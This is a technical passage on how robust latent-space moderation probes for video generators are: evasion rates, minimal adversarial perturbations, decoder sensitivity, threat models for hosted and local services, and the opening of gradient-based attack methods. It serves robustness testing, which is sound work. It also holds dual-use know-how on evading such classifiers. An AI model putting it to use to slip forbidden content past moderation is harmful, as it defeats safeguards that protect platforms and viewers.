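Someone has to look at the decoded video to tell whether a flipped verdict means the probe has failed. The table sorts the results for a cat video that the probe originally flagged.

| Outcome | Probe's verdict | Decoded video | Failure of the probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes to "not violating" | Still shows a cat | Yes |
| Content becomes acceptable | Changes to "not violating" | Shows an empty garden | No, the new verdict is correct |
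| Breakdown | May change | Shows no recognisable scene | No, there is no usable video |
| No effect | Stays "violating" | Still shows a cat | No |

The probe could also keep flagging a video after the cat has disappeared, which would be a false alarm. Mixing up these outcomes can distort a robustness figure. Suppose a tester perturbs 100 flagged latents and the verdict flips for 60. If 25 of those 60 videos still show a cat, 20 no longer do and 15 have broken down, the evasion rate is 25%, not 60%.

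Testers should check at least a sample of the decoded videos by hand. An output classifier would be faster, but the same perturbation might fool it too, or might leave artefacts that cause it to misclassify the video.

Tests with random noise give some idea of how much noise it takes to degrade the output. In *RB-LDC*, Jeong, Jeon and Kim (2026) added noise to an image model's latents halfway through sampling, applied a simple correction and let the model finish. They scored the results with FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better). FID was 9.6 without the added noise, 9.8 with noise a tenth as strong as the latent, and 148 with noise as strong as the latent. Because FID compares whole sets of images, it could miss a change of subject in a single image. The remaining denoising steps may also have removed some of the noise, whereas a finished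 latent goes to the decoder without any such steps.

### The shortest perturbation that fools a linear probe

For a linear probe, the shortest perturbation that flips the verdict can be calculated exactly. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the latent entries plus a constant:

$$s = w\cdot z + b$$

Here $s$ is the raw, unbounded score before any conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Let the weight vector $w$ have length 1 and entries of equal magnitude. Each weight is then $\pm 1/\sqrt{1{,}123{,}200}$, or about ±0.00094. Suppose a video scores 10 above the threshold, so its margin is 10.

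A perturbation changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that lowers the score most points directly against $w$, and because $w$ has length 1, it lowers the score by exactly its own length. The shortest perturbation that brings the score down to the threshold is therefore

$$\delta^* = -10\,w,\qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = 10,\qquad \|\delta^*\|_\infty = \frac{10}{1{,}060}\approx 0.0094$$

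The latent's entries each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so its Euclidean length is about 1,060. The perturbation is less than 1% as long and changes no entry by more than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

A random perturbation of length 10 typically changes the score by only 10/1,060, or about 0.01, because its contributions mostly cancel. To change the score by 10, it would typically need a length of about 10,600, which is ten times that of the latent and far more than enough to destroy the video. Testing with random noise would therefore not show how small a chosen perturbation can be and still change the score by that much.

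The margin in this example is assumed, and the result scales with it. If the latent entries varied independently, the scores of different videos would have a standard deviation of 1, so a margin of 10 would be very large. In real latents, neighbouring entries tend to vary together, so scores can vary much more. With a margin of 200, the shortest successful perturbation would be 19% as long as the latent.

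The L-infinity figure also depends on how the weights are distributed. If the probe used only one entry in every hundred, with equal weights, the shortest perturbation would still have length 10, but each entry it used would have to move by 0.094, ten times as far as before. A claim that a probe is robust is therefore incomplete without the norm. The same is true of a certified radius, the size below which a proof guarantees that the decision won't change.

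### Probes that are not linear

Near a latent, a smooth probe behaves much like a linear one, with the gradient (the rate at which the raw score changes with each entry) in place of the weights. Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient gives a first estimate of the size of the shortest successful perturbation. But the gradient changes as the latent moves, so the true distance is longer than the estimate if the gradient weakens along the way and may be shorter if it strengthens.

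The linear estimate goes wrong faster when the function is more curved. In justifying FlowGuard's linear map, Yang and colleagues give the standard bound that the error grows at most with the square of the distance if the gradient changes at a limited rate. Doubling the length of a perturbation can therefore quadruple the largest possible error. *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) examines such departures from linearity in trained image encoders by following the response to individual images as the perturbation grows.

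The larger probe built by Khatri and Prabhu could be more or less robust than the linear example. It averages over 345 positions in each latent frame, which heavily dilutes a change confined to one position. However, it applies the same filters everywhere, so a faint pattern repeated across the frame might push many positions in the same direction. We can't tell from the architecture alone which effect matters more.

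The probe's final score can also hide the margin needed for this calculation. The probe converts the raw scores for its two classes into probabilities, which flatten out near 1. A video with a probability of 0.95 has a gap of 2.9 between its raw scores, while one with a probability of 0.9999 has a gap of 9.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the two videos seem almost equally secure because their probability margins are 0.45 and 0.4999, even though the second video's raw-score gap is about three times as large. A tester should therefore compute margins from the raw scores.

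### How strongly the decoder reacts

Whether anyone could see a perturbation of length 10 depends on the decoder. Write the decoder as a function $D$ that turns a latent $z$ into frames. Its Jacobian, $J_D$, is a table with one row for each colour value in the frames and one column for each latent entry. Each cell gives the rate at which that colour value changes with that latent entry. For a small perturbation,

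$$D(z+\delta)\approx D(z)+J_D\,\delta,\qquad \|D(z+\delta)-D(z)\|_2^2\approx \delta^\top J_D^\top J_D\,\delta$$

For the CogVideoX example, the table would have 50.8 million rows and 1.12 million columns, or about 57 trillion numbers, far too many to store. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, avoid storing such a table for image decoders by estimating how strongly each latent entry affects the picture. They give every output value a random weight, add up the weighted values, and use one backward pass through the decoder to compute the derivative of the total with respect to each latent entry. They then square these derivatives and average them over several random draws of the weights. Eight draws were enough on their image datasets.

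They also found that decoders are more sensitive to changes in some images than in others. They measured this with the 20 largest singular values of the decoder's Jacobian, which are the factors by which it stretches changes in the most sensitive directions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contain varied photographs, images with more fine detail tended to have larger values, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.64. On CelebA, a set of aligned celebrity portraits, the correlation was −0.29. A single latent budget could therefore allow a more visible change in one scene than in another.

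The direction of the change matters even more. Jeong and colleagues first transformed the latents so that every direction had about the same variance and no two were correlated, so differences in channel scale can't explain their results. They then compared the squared change in the image between the decoder's most and least sensitive directions. The ratio was 4 for the four channels at one position of Stable Diffusion's latent, and 1,013 for blocks of 512 latent entries in a newer autoencoder, VA-VAE. Because these ratios are for squared changes, a step of fixed length in the most sensitive direction changed the image 2 times as much as one in the least sensitive direction for Stable Diffusion, and about 32 times as much for VA-VAE.

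The same team measured the effect on 256 photographs. An image model estimated their clean latents from versions halfway between noise and the finished latent. The researchers then corrected part of each estimate's error, either in the most sensitive directions or in the least sensitive ones. Each correction removed 2.7% of the squared latent error. Correcting the most sensitive directions reduced the squared error of the decoded image by 19%, while correcting the least sensitive ones reduced it by only 0.3%.

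Which directions count as sensitive depends on how the researcher compares the images. When Jeong and colleagues compared the outputs of an image-recognition network instead of raw pixels, the sensitive directions changed substantially. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) handles such comparisons by multiplying the decoder's Jacobian by that of a further network $F$ applied to the picture. If $F$ is a classifier, the product approximates a change of meaning. In one test on handwritten digits, with a digit classifier as $F$, the shortest path between two latents passed through as few groups of other digits as possible. The three senses of "small" can then be written in the same notation:

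$$\text{latent distance: }\|\delta\|_2,\qquad \text{visible difference: }\|J_D\,\delta\|_2,\qquad \text{change of meaning: }\|J_F J_D\,\delta\|_2$$

The formula for meaning is only as reliable as $F$, a network that perturbations may fool. All the measures except latent distance are approximations that hold only for small changes.

A tester should measure more than latent distance, as an example with a two-entry latent shows. Suppose the decoder multiplies changes in the first entry by 10 and changes in the second by 0.5. A linear probe has weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the margin is 1. The shortest successful perturbation lowers the entries by 0.6 and 0.8. It has length 1 and changes the picture by 6.0. Lowering only the second entry, by 1.25, reduces the score just as much. This perturbation is 25% longer but changes the picture by only 0.63, about a tenth as much. In this example, a tester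 who looked only for the shortest perturbation would miss a much less visible one.

The same thing could happen with a real probe if it relies on directions that barely affect the decoder's output. Khatri and Prabhu report neither their probe's gradients nor the sensitivity of the CogVideoX decoder, so their results can't show whether their probe relies on such directions. Rao and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues measured still-image decoders. A video decoder also turns one latent frame into about four frames, so a change in a single latent frame might appear as flicker, which a distance averaged over the whole clip would understate.

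## Whether a small perturbation would flip the classifier: the evidence

No published experiment appears to have perturbed a video latent until a moderation probe missed a violation that viewers could still see. The argument that this would work rests on three claims:

1. Close to most latents that an ordinarily trained probe classifies correctly, there are others that it gets wrong.
2. The decoder turns at least some of those nearby latents into almost the same video.
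3. If someone makes the change before the last denoising step, the remaining steps do not undo it.

Experiments on related classifiers make it very likely that misclassified latents lie close to correctly classified ones. It is less certain that the change would be imperceptible in the decoded video, because nobody seems to have measured a video decoder and a probe together. For still images, at least, a change made at the very start of denoising can alter a classifier's output at the end.

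The claim about denoising doesn't apply when someone perturbs a finished latent. But the same perturbation must then both flip the classifier's decision and leave the violation in the video, so showing that each is possible separately isn't enough.

### How close the nearest misclassified latent is

Khatri and Prabhu trained their probe on stored latents with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probe assigns more probability to the correct label. Their published procedure includes no perturbed latents, so nothing in it trains the probe to classify nearby latents the same way. Accuracy on test clips doesn't measure whether small perturbations change the classification, and neither do the margins between raw scores alone. Doubling all the weights and biases in the probe's last layer would double every margin, but the shortest perturbation that changes a classification would stay the same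 length because the gradient would double too.

Image classifiers trained this way usually misclassify some inputs very close to ones they classify correctly, as did the car detector that Szegedy and colleagues built on frozen features. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, ran a similar test on generated images. They kept an image diffusion model's weights fixed and changed only the random noise from which it starts. They generated 100 images for each of 13 ImageNet classes and kept the 1,179 that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled correctly. For each one, they searched for a change to the starting noise that would make ResNet-50 mislabel the finished image. They allowed no entry of the noise to change by more than 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

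The paper that proposes SDO, a method for computing the gradient, compares it with two older methods. LPIPS uses features from a neural network to measure how different two images look, and is 0 for identical images.

| Gradient method | Images mislabelled | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDO | 96.32% | 0.023 | 58.2 |
| AdjointDPM | 52.54% | 0.098 | 85.3 |
| DOODL | 51.61% | 0.084 | 70.4 |

The classifier was the same in all three rows. The older search methods were too weak, so a tester who had only those might have wrongly concluded that ResNet-50 withstands nearly half of such attacks. Any future report that a latent probe survived a test may likewise reflect a weak search.

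The FID figures are hard to interpret because Dou and colleagues give none for the unperturbed images. They also compared images from 13 classes with the whole ImageNet validation set, so even unperturbed images would probably have scored poorly. The LPIPS of 0.023 is better evidence that the images hardly changed, although they report no check by human viewers.

Unlike a moderation probe, ResNet-50 takes in finished pictures and chooses among 1,000 labels. Any wrong label counted as a success. ImageNet includes more than 100 dog breeds, so mistaking one terrier breed for another would count. A moderation probe has only two outputs, and an evader has to cross the one boundary between them. However, the CogVideoX latent has about 23 times as many entries as a 128 × 128 colour image, which gives a search many more small changes to combine.

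### Video latents under optimisation

The closest experiments on video come from research on quality rather than moderation. Some researchers train a latent reward model, a network that scores how good a partly denoised video will look, and use its score to steer or improve the generator. *LatSearch* (2026) describes one that takes the partly denoised latent, the step number and the prompt as inputs. It is much like a moderation probe that checks a video midway through generation, except that it scores quality.

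In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a scorer of this kind. They attached a small network to the eighth block of the denoiser in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 and trained it on pairs of better and worse videos. They then froze the network and updated the generator to score higher on it. The score levelled off near 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like artefacts by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

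In a slower run, the team also trained the generator to keep matching real videos. The last two columns show scores from VBench, a standard set of tests for generated video, where higher is better.

| Generator updates | Score | Motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The scorer increasingly favoured videos in which little moved. The exact figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports an image quality of 60.01 after 500 updates, possibly from a different run, and an appendix shows no clear upward trend in the score when the generator also trains on real videos. The paper more consistently shows scores holding steady or rising while the videos get worse.

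This is good evidence that a small classifier of video latents can misclassify, with high confidence, latents unlike those it was trained on, and that following its gradient quickly produces such latents. It is weaker evidence that these latents lie close to ordinary ones, because Su and colleagues changed the generator's weights instead of adding a bounded perturbation, and the videos visibly degraded. An evader would often gain nothing from a blurred or frozen clip.

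Their scorer was also easier to mislead than a good moderation probe might be. It picked the better video in only 76.4% of held-out pairs, and its scores correlated at 0.54 with measured image quality. Because the scorer uses the denoiser's own layers, updating the generator probably changed the scorer's features as well as the latents. The average score of real latents fell from 0.551 to 0.540 during the slower run, which fits this explanation, although a change that small could also be due to random sampling. Updating the generator would not change most moderation probes.

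Su and colleagues give three reasons why latent scorers are easy to exploit. First, latents are continuous, so tiny changes can move the score, whereas a language model's output changes by at least a whole word or word fragment at a time. Second, there is no decoder between the generator and the scorer. Third, the gradient passes through only one denoising step. All three reasons apply to a moderation probe that reads latents during generation. The experiments do not establish them, however, because they compare latent scorers with one another and not with a scorer of decoded frames.

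### When the score falls because the content changed

A search that lowers a probe's score may do so by removing the forbidden content, in which case the lower score is correct. This happened in an experiment in *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025). CLIP is a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and Latent-CLIP does the same for a latent. The researchers adjusted the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo, a fast image model, to move its output away from what Latent-CLIP scored as inappropriate, and the model produced fewer inappropriate images. For categories such as violence, this worked slightly better than steering with an ordinary CLIP model, which needs decoded pictures.

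The result is evidence against the assumption that a latent classifier's gradient leads only to meaningless patterns. For Latent-CLIP, it led at least partly to changes in what the picture showed. But the researchers wanted the content to change, and the search didn't penalise removing it. The experiment didn't look for perturbations that lower the score while keeping the content, which is what an evader would want.

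Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, distinguish two ways optimising noise against a score can go wrong. The scorer may have a shortcut that lets the score rise while the images remain barely distinguishable from ordinary ones, or the images may stop resembling anything the model would normally generate. Someone trying to evade a probe would look for the shortcut, but the team studied only the abnormal images.

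Their best-known example started with the prompt "black duck" and optimised the image for brightness. After 50 rounds the duck was white. The score was the average of all pixel values, so it could rise only if the image actually became brighter. The example therefore shows an image departing from its prompt while the score remains accurate. *MIRA* (2025) describes a similar failure with a learned score. Optimising the noise for a prompt about a fly produced an image that an aesthetic scorer rated highly but that no longer followed the prompt.

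A further experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closer to showing a misled classifier. They optimised Stable Diffusion's noise for one of three learned scores of image appeal and used the other two as a check. When they raised the aesthetic score without restraining the noise, the other two fell. Part of the gain was therefore specific to the aesthetic scorer, as it would be if the search were exploiting that scorer's errors. The effect was milder than in the brightness test, and it disappeared when the team penalised noise that a normal distribution would almost never produce. The aesthetic score still rose about as fast with this penalty.

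Whether a search changes the content or only the score probably depends on what the classifier has learned. Su and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kim and Sim that attributes this sort of exploitation to sharp, non-robust gradients in the scorer. If a probe for cat videos relies on shapes and fur, the easiest way to lower its score may be to make the animal less like a cat. But a search can lower the score without changing the cat if the probe relies on compression traces that accompanied cats in its training data. The CogVideoX probe's training clips differ in source as well as content, so there is a serious possibility that it relies on such traces.

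### Whether the decoder would hide the change

The experiment by Dou and colleagues can't show what a decoder would do, because their ImageNet model appears to denoise pixels directly, without a decoder. Attacks that use latent diffusion models against image classifiers do involve a decoder. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues 50 papers on adversarial uses of diffusion models and related baselines, and 18 of those papers target image classifiers. One of the survey's six categories covers attacks that perturb the latent of a frozen diffusion model, as Chen and colleagues did. The survey describes this image research as mature. Its other areas are language models, vision-language models and defences, with no separate area for classifiers that read latents.

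In those image attacks the classifier examines the decoded picture, so the decoder has to carry the perturbation into the pixels in a form that misleads the classifier but not a person. A latent probe is easier to evade in this respect because it scores the latent before decoding. A perturbation that the decoder discarded completely would still lower the score. The still-image decoders that Jeong and colleagues measured responded more strongly to some latent directions than to others. However, a decoder can ignore few latent entries, because it has to rebuild every frame from far fewer of them than there are colour values.

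It is an open question whether a probe's gradient points towards the sensitive or the insensitive directions. A probe that has learned to recognise visible content should respond to the same features that the decoder turns into visible content, so lowering its score would tend to alter the video. But training doesn't penalise the probe for using directions whose effects viewers can't see. If violating and acceptable clips in the training set happen to differ along those directions, the probe will use them.

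The perturbation could also be so small that its direction would hardly matter to the decoded video. In the linear example, the shortest successful change was less than 1% as long as the latent. The noise test by Jeong and colleagues suggests that even a much larger random change can leave image quality almost intact, at least when some denoising steps remain. If a real probe's margin were as small relative to its gradient as in the linear example, most decoders would probably produce a nearly identical video. Nobody has published the margins and gradients needed to check this.

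Xue and colleagues show some images decoded from latents that they perturbed directly. They do not measure how much these images differ from the originals, and their experiment did not include a classifier, so we can't tell from them whether a perturbation strong enough to flip a probe's output would be visible.

An evader can also tolerate some visible damage to the video. A cat video with slightly odd colours or a faint flicker still breaks a rule against cats. Evasion therefore does not require the decoder to produce almost the same video, and evidence that the video changes visibly would not rule evasion out.

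### Whether the change survives the remaining steps

If the probe reads only the finished latent, a change made earlier must still affect that latent when denoising ends. Dou and colleagues showed that this is possible. They changed the noise before the first of 30 denoising steps, and the finished images still misled ResNet-50, with a 96% success rate. Their search could find changes that lasted because it took the denoising steps into account. An arbitrary change of the same size might well have faded.

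To evade a probe that checks once, midway through generation, a perturbation only has to lower the score at that step. If later steps then remove the perturbation, the evader benefits, because the video returns to what it would have been without it. Such fading would make it harder to evade a detector such as LVD, which checks 20 successive steps. With LVD's threshold at 60%, at least nine of the 20 verdicts would have to be wrong for a clip to pass.

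How much of a perturbation reaches the clean-latent estimate depends on how the denoiser responds to it. Xue and colleagues tested this response, though for another purpose. They added a perturbation $\delta$ to the clean latent of an image, mixed in noise as in training, and chose $\delta$ to make the denoiser's noise prediction as wrong as possible. Each entry of the latent could change by up to 0.5 in normalised units, nearly ten times the budget they allowed for pixels. The predicted noise still looked reasonable, and they conclude that the denoiser is robust.

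Writing the prediction as the true noise plus an error, $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon + e$, and putting it into the formula for the clean-latent estimate gives

$$\hat z = z + \delta - \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,e$$

If the error $e$ is small, the estimate contains the whole perturbation, because a denoiser that correctly identifies the noise leaves everything else, including $\delta$, in its estimate of the picture. A probe that takes in this estimate would then receive all of $\delta$, so the stability that Xue and colleagues observed does not protect such a probe and may even help an evader.

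This inference is safest late in denoising. At the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule, the factor in front of $e$ is almost 15, so even a modest error could far exceed the perturbation. The evidence that the error is small is also only visual, since Xue and colleagues show pictures of these attacks but give no error rates. For a second set of pictures, they raised the budget to 16 times their usual pixel budget, then added noise to the perturbed latents and denoised them again. The results still resembled the decoded perturbed latents, as the formula predicts if the denoiser treats the perturbation as content.

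The situation is different when someone adds the perturbation to a latent that is already noisy, because the denoiser may take it for noise and remove it. In a flow-matching model, the change in the clean-latent estimate is

$$\Delta\hat z = \delta + (1-t)\,\Delta\hat v$$

where $\Delta\hat v$ is the change that $\delta$ causes in the predicted velocity. If the prediction doesn't react, the whole perturbation passes into the estimate. To cancel it, the velocity would have to change by $-\delta/(1-t)$. For example, if someone raises one entry by 0.05 at $t = 0.8$, the predicted velocity for that entry has to drop by 0.25. A denoiser has had plenty of training in removing random noise. It has had none in removing a pattern chosen to mislead a particular probe, and whether it would treat such a pattern as noise or as content has to be tested.

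### Why a stable denoiser does not mean a robust probe

Xue and colleagues found the encoder fragile and the denoiser stable. They tested perturbations meant to protect pictures from imitation, including PhotoGuard, which pushes the encoded latent towards that of an unrelated picture without targeting the denoiser, and AdvDM, which is designed to spoil the denoiser's predictions. With pixel changes of at most 16/255, PhotoGuard raised the FID of mildly edited pictures from 62 to 342, and AdvDM raised it to 252. When the team encoded a protected picture and decoded it without denoising, the result already showed the same sort of blur or coloured pattern as the finished edits, so most of the damage had happened in the encoder.

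Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different ranking in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*. They perturbed photographs to disrupt one component of a model at a time, then used PSNR, in decibels, to compare the model's edits of the perturbed photographs with its edits of the clean ones. A lower PSNR means the perturbation changed the edit more.

| Target of the perturbation | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Instruct-pix2pix |
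|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 15.58 | 9.89 |
| Denoising network | 11.82 | 11.87 |
| Decoding | 13.39 | 9.81 |
| None (random noise) | 15.49 | 12.13 |

The encoder is not always the weak point. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, perturbations aimed at the encoder did no more damage than random noise, while those aimed at the denoiser did far more. On Instruct-pix2pix, an editing model, attacking the denoiser was the least effective of the three options.

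The two studies can be reconciled because they perturbed different things. Zhang and colleagues changed the photograph, so every perturbation passed through the encoder before it reached the denoiser. The encoder may have turned a small pixel change into a large latent change, which then disrupted the denoiser. Their results don't show that a small change made directly to the latent would have the same effect. Xue and colleagues tested such changes and saw little disruption. An encoder's fragility still matters for services that accept reference images, since a user's picture enters the model through the encoder.

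Neither study attacked a classifier, and a probe is an easier target than a denoiser. An attack on a denoiser has to corrupt a prediction with as many entries as the latent itself, while an attack on a probe only has to move a single score across a threshold. Xue and colleagues also needed their perturbations to work across randomly drawn noise and different denoising steps, which they suggest may be why the denoiser held up so well. A probe on a finished latent adds no randomness of its own, so a perturbation has to work on only one fixed input.

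The amount of training data also differs. Image and video generators learn from enormous collections with noise of every strength mixed in, while Khatri and Prabhu trained their probe on 8,830 clips. A detector such as InGuard's learns from the imperfect estimates of actual generations. Exposure to some variation of this kind should help it tolerate accidental errors in the latent, though not necessarily a deliberately chosen perturbation.

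Results on pixel-space models illustrate the difference. Xue and colleagues couldn't disrupt one by perturbing its input picture, even with the same budget that had worked on latent models. Dou and colleagues used what appears to be a model of the same kind and found starting noise that misled ResNet-50 in 96% of cases. The comparison isn't exact, because one attack changed the input picture and the other changed the starting noise. Still, the generator could produce normal-looking pictures that the classifier got wrong.

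A probe built from the denoiser's own layers, like Wukong's, is not necessarily as stable as the denoiser. The scorer in Su and colleagues' experiments used features from Wan2.1's denoising network and still gave high scores to videos that had lost their detail and motion, though training had also altered those layers. Even with the layers frozen, the small network on top would have learned only from ordinary examples, and a perturbation could exploit its errors while barely changing the denoiser's predictions.

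## Who can change a latent, and which attack methods then apply

Misclassified latents are a risk only where someone can produce them, even if they lie close to correctly classified ones. Someone who uploads a CogVideoX latent chooses all 1.12 million numbers in it, but typing a prompt gives little control over them. A threat model captures such differences by specifying what an attacker knows, can change and can observe.

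### Knowledge, control and feedback

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers on diffusion models into three groups. Black-box attackers see only the finished images. Grey-box attackers can also extract the denoising network's output at each step, but not its parameters. White-box attackers have access to everything, including parameters and source code, as does anyone who downloads an open model.

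A service with a latent probe runs two networks, the generator and the probe, and an attacker may know one much better than the other. Suppose a company runs the public version of CogVideoX and checks its latents with a private probe. An outsider then has white-box access to the generator but only black-box access to the probe, and could compute latents on their own hardware without learning how the probe scores them.

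Having a copy of the probe doesn't let someone edit a latent on the company's server. In their threat model for LVD, Pang and colleagues assume that users can submit prompts, including optimised ones, and see the resulting videos, but that only the model's owner can read internal values. Under these assumptions, no user can perturb a latent directly.

Feedback determines how quickly an attacker can learn from failed attempts. Khatri and Prabhu's probe returns its score and the decoded video to the caller, which would normally be the service's own software, and the caller decides whether to withhold the clip. If the company passed the score on to customers, they would learn how close each clip came to the threshold.

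A plain refusal reveals much less, especially if several checks could have caused it. Timing may still narrow down the cause, because a detector that works during generation can refuse a clip sooner than an output classifier can. The number of attempts also matters, and Alotaibi and Ahmed list it in their survey as a separate part of the threat model.

### Users of a hosted service

Most users control only the prompt. They can't perturb the latent by a chosen amount, because changing one word may move it a long way. For any given starting noise, most nearby latents can't be produced by any prompt. An attacker using prompts therefore has to search the generator's ordinary outputs for a video that the probe misclassifies.

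The published tests used prompts reworded to get past other filters. A search for prompts guided by the probe's own classifications would be a harder test, but nobody seems to have published one for a latent probe.

Prompts optimised for one system vary in how well they work on another. *InGuard* tested two older collections of adversarial prompts, both tuned against early versions of Stable Diffusion, on five newer image models. Depending on the model, 45% to 60% of the images generated from Ring-A-Bell prompts contained the targeted sexual content, compared with 1% to 26% for MMA-Diffusion prompts. The experiment measured whether the prompts produced the content, not whether they evaded a detector. It also didn't test unoptimised versions of the same prompts, so some of the Ring-A-Bell prompts might have worked without tuning.

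Repeating an unaltered prompt is a useful baseline for prompt attacks. Khatri and Prabhu's larger probe missed about 4% of violating test clips. If each new generation had an independent 4% chance of passing, 25 attempts would yield at least one unflagged clip 64% of the time. Repeated generations from one prompt are not independent, and some prompts may produce only clips that score far above the threshold. Still, a tester who reports that a prompt attack succeeded within 25 attempts should also report how often the unaltered prompt would succeed in the same number of attempts.

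A reference image or video gives the user finer control because pixel values can change by small amounts, although the encoder may amplify those changes. In CogVideoX's image-to-video version, the encoded picture enters the denoiser only as extra channels, so a perturbation of the picture can influence every step but is not part of the latent that the probe scores. The image-variation models studied in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* use the picture more directly, starting denoising from a mixture of the encoded picture and random noise. With the mixing formula of Ho and colleagues, a perturbation $\delta$ of the encoded picture enters that mixture as $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\delta$. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the perturbation is halved and mixed with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.87.

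The user of a hosted service usually doesn't know what that noise will be. A useful perturbation would therefore have to work for most random draws, which is harder than fooling a probe once on a fixed latent. Researchers have perturbed pictures to disrupt image editing, but apparently not to lower a probe's score. Even unperturbed pictures lowered LVD's detection rate on AnimateDiff.

Some services also let users choose the seed, a whole number from which the software generates the starting noise. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, so a user can't adjust a seed gradually and can only try many and keep the ones that work. Choosing the seed also makes the result repeatable. Pang and colleagues point out that DDIM, run without added randomness, always produces the same final latent from a given starting latent. If the generator's weights are public, a user could in principle reproduce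 the service's latent at home, as long as the hardware and software match closely enough.

A service that accepted the starting noise as an array would give users far more control. Dou and colleagues misled an image classifier by slightly changing such an array. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* optimises the noise against a network that scores latents, though to remove content rather than keep it.

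Add-on models change the generator's weights. The most common type, LoRA, is a small file of weight adjustments that teaches a model a new style or subject. The sharing site Civitai says its users trained 446,000 of them in 2024 (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). An add-on could be trained to produce latents that a probe scores as acceptable, much as Su and colleagues trained a video generator to raise the score of a latent quality scorer. The videos deteriorated in that experiment, so the add-on's author would also have to preserve video quality.

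An add-on could also weaken moderation by accident. A probe trained on the base model's latents may be less accurate after the add-on alters the weights, just as FlowGuard was less accurate on unfamiliar generators. Pang and colleagues kept the same LoRA module when they moved AnimateDiff from text to image inputs, so their results don't cover swapping one add-on for another.

### Services that split generation with the user's device

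Some systems split the work between a server and the user's device and send the latent from one to the other. The effect on moderation depends on which way the latent is sent. In *EC-Diff* (2025), a large model in the cloud runs the early denoising steps and a smaller model on the device runs the rest. The server can check the latent with a probe before sending it, so the user can alter it only after that check.

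Once the latent is on the device, the user could give the smaller model a different prompt or modify the model itself, so they wouldn't need to fool the probe. How much the content could change depends on how many steps remain. Making the probe resistant to perturbations wouldn't prevent these changes, because the check happens too early.

In the opposite arrangement, the device creates the latent and the server turns it into frames. Hugging Face's *Hybrid Inference* page describes an experimental free service that runs parts of generation that need expensive hardware. Models with a remote decoder include the video model HunyuanVideo. An example in the *Diffusers documentation* sends a remote decoder an array of random numbers, so the input doesn't have to come from a generator.

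If a service like this checked incoming latents with a probe, the user would control the probe's entire input, while the company would control the probe and the decoder. Direct perturbation would then be a realistic threat. The user could repeat the attack on one fixed latent, with no denoising steps to disturb the result.

Such a probe would prevent less harm when the decoder is public than when it is available only on the company's servers. HunyuanVideo's weights are open, so if the company refused to decode a user's latent, the user could still produce the forbidden video by decoding it on another machine.

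Such services may be rare. *RISE* (2026), which also divides work between a large and a small model, notes that most research on faster diffusion still focuses on one model at a time. The same exposure could arise if a video platform encoded uploaded clips and ran a latent probe on the resulting latents. A perturbation made in the latent would then have to survive decoding, any file compression and the platform's own encoder.

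### People who run the model themselves

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has the most control. If the model came with a latent probe that blocks cat videos, they could compute the probe's gradient, search for a small perturbation and check that the decoded video still shows a cat. But removing the probe takes less work, succeeds every time and leaves the video unchanged.

This has already happened with an image model. Kamachee and colleagues report that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a classifier to block sexual content, but people who downloaded the model could "trivially" disable the classifier. They argue that imperfect obstacles can still reduce misuse, and recommend filtering the training data and adding safeguards to the model after training. A separate classifier is a much weaker obstacle, because removing it leaves the generator's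 abilities intact.

Anyone who can edit the latent directly can usually also remove the probe, so robustness to direct perturbation matters most when a company receives latents from outside and checks them on its own machines.

An insider at the company is a partial exception. An engineer who can edit latents on the server can probably switch off the probe too, but colleagues might notice the code change or the missing scores, whereas a perturbation would leave the probe running and its records looking normal. An insider who can only read files could steal a copy of the probe, which would give outsiders white-box knowledge of it. These are inferences about incentives rather than findings from reported incidents.

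For open weights, research on white-box attacks is largely pointless, since the people best able to carry out these attacks don't need them. We would learn little about misuse of downloaded models from a paper showing that researchers could perturb their own latents to get past their own probe.

White-box tests are still useful for a hosted service because they give a worst case. If no perturbation within a given budget can change the probe's classification of a latent, an attacker with less knowledge can't find one. Testers can rarely show that no such perturbation exists, but a strong white-box search is more likely to find one than a search with less information.

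The bound applies only to changes within the tested budget, and someone who rewords a prompt or supplies a different picture may move the latent much further than that. A probe could withstand every perturbation shorter than 10 and still miss a cat video generated from an unusual prompt.

White-box attacks can also transfer. An outsider might develop a perturbation against a substitute probe and then use it on the private one. White-box research would test whether this works, which depends on how much the two probes have in common.

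### Methods that use the probe's gradients

Take a harmless probe that tells cat videos from dog videos, and suppose a tester wants to know whether a small perturbation could make it label a cat as a dog. With white-box access, the tester can compute how the loss changes with each latent entry. The loss $\ell$ is low when the probe is confident in the correct label and high when it is confidently wrong. Projected gradient ascent raises it in repeated small steps:

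$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(z+\delta_k,\,y)\big)\Big)$$

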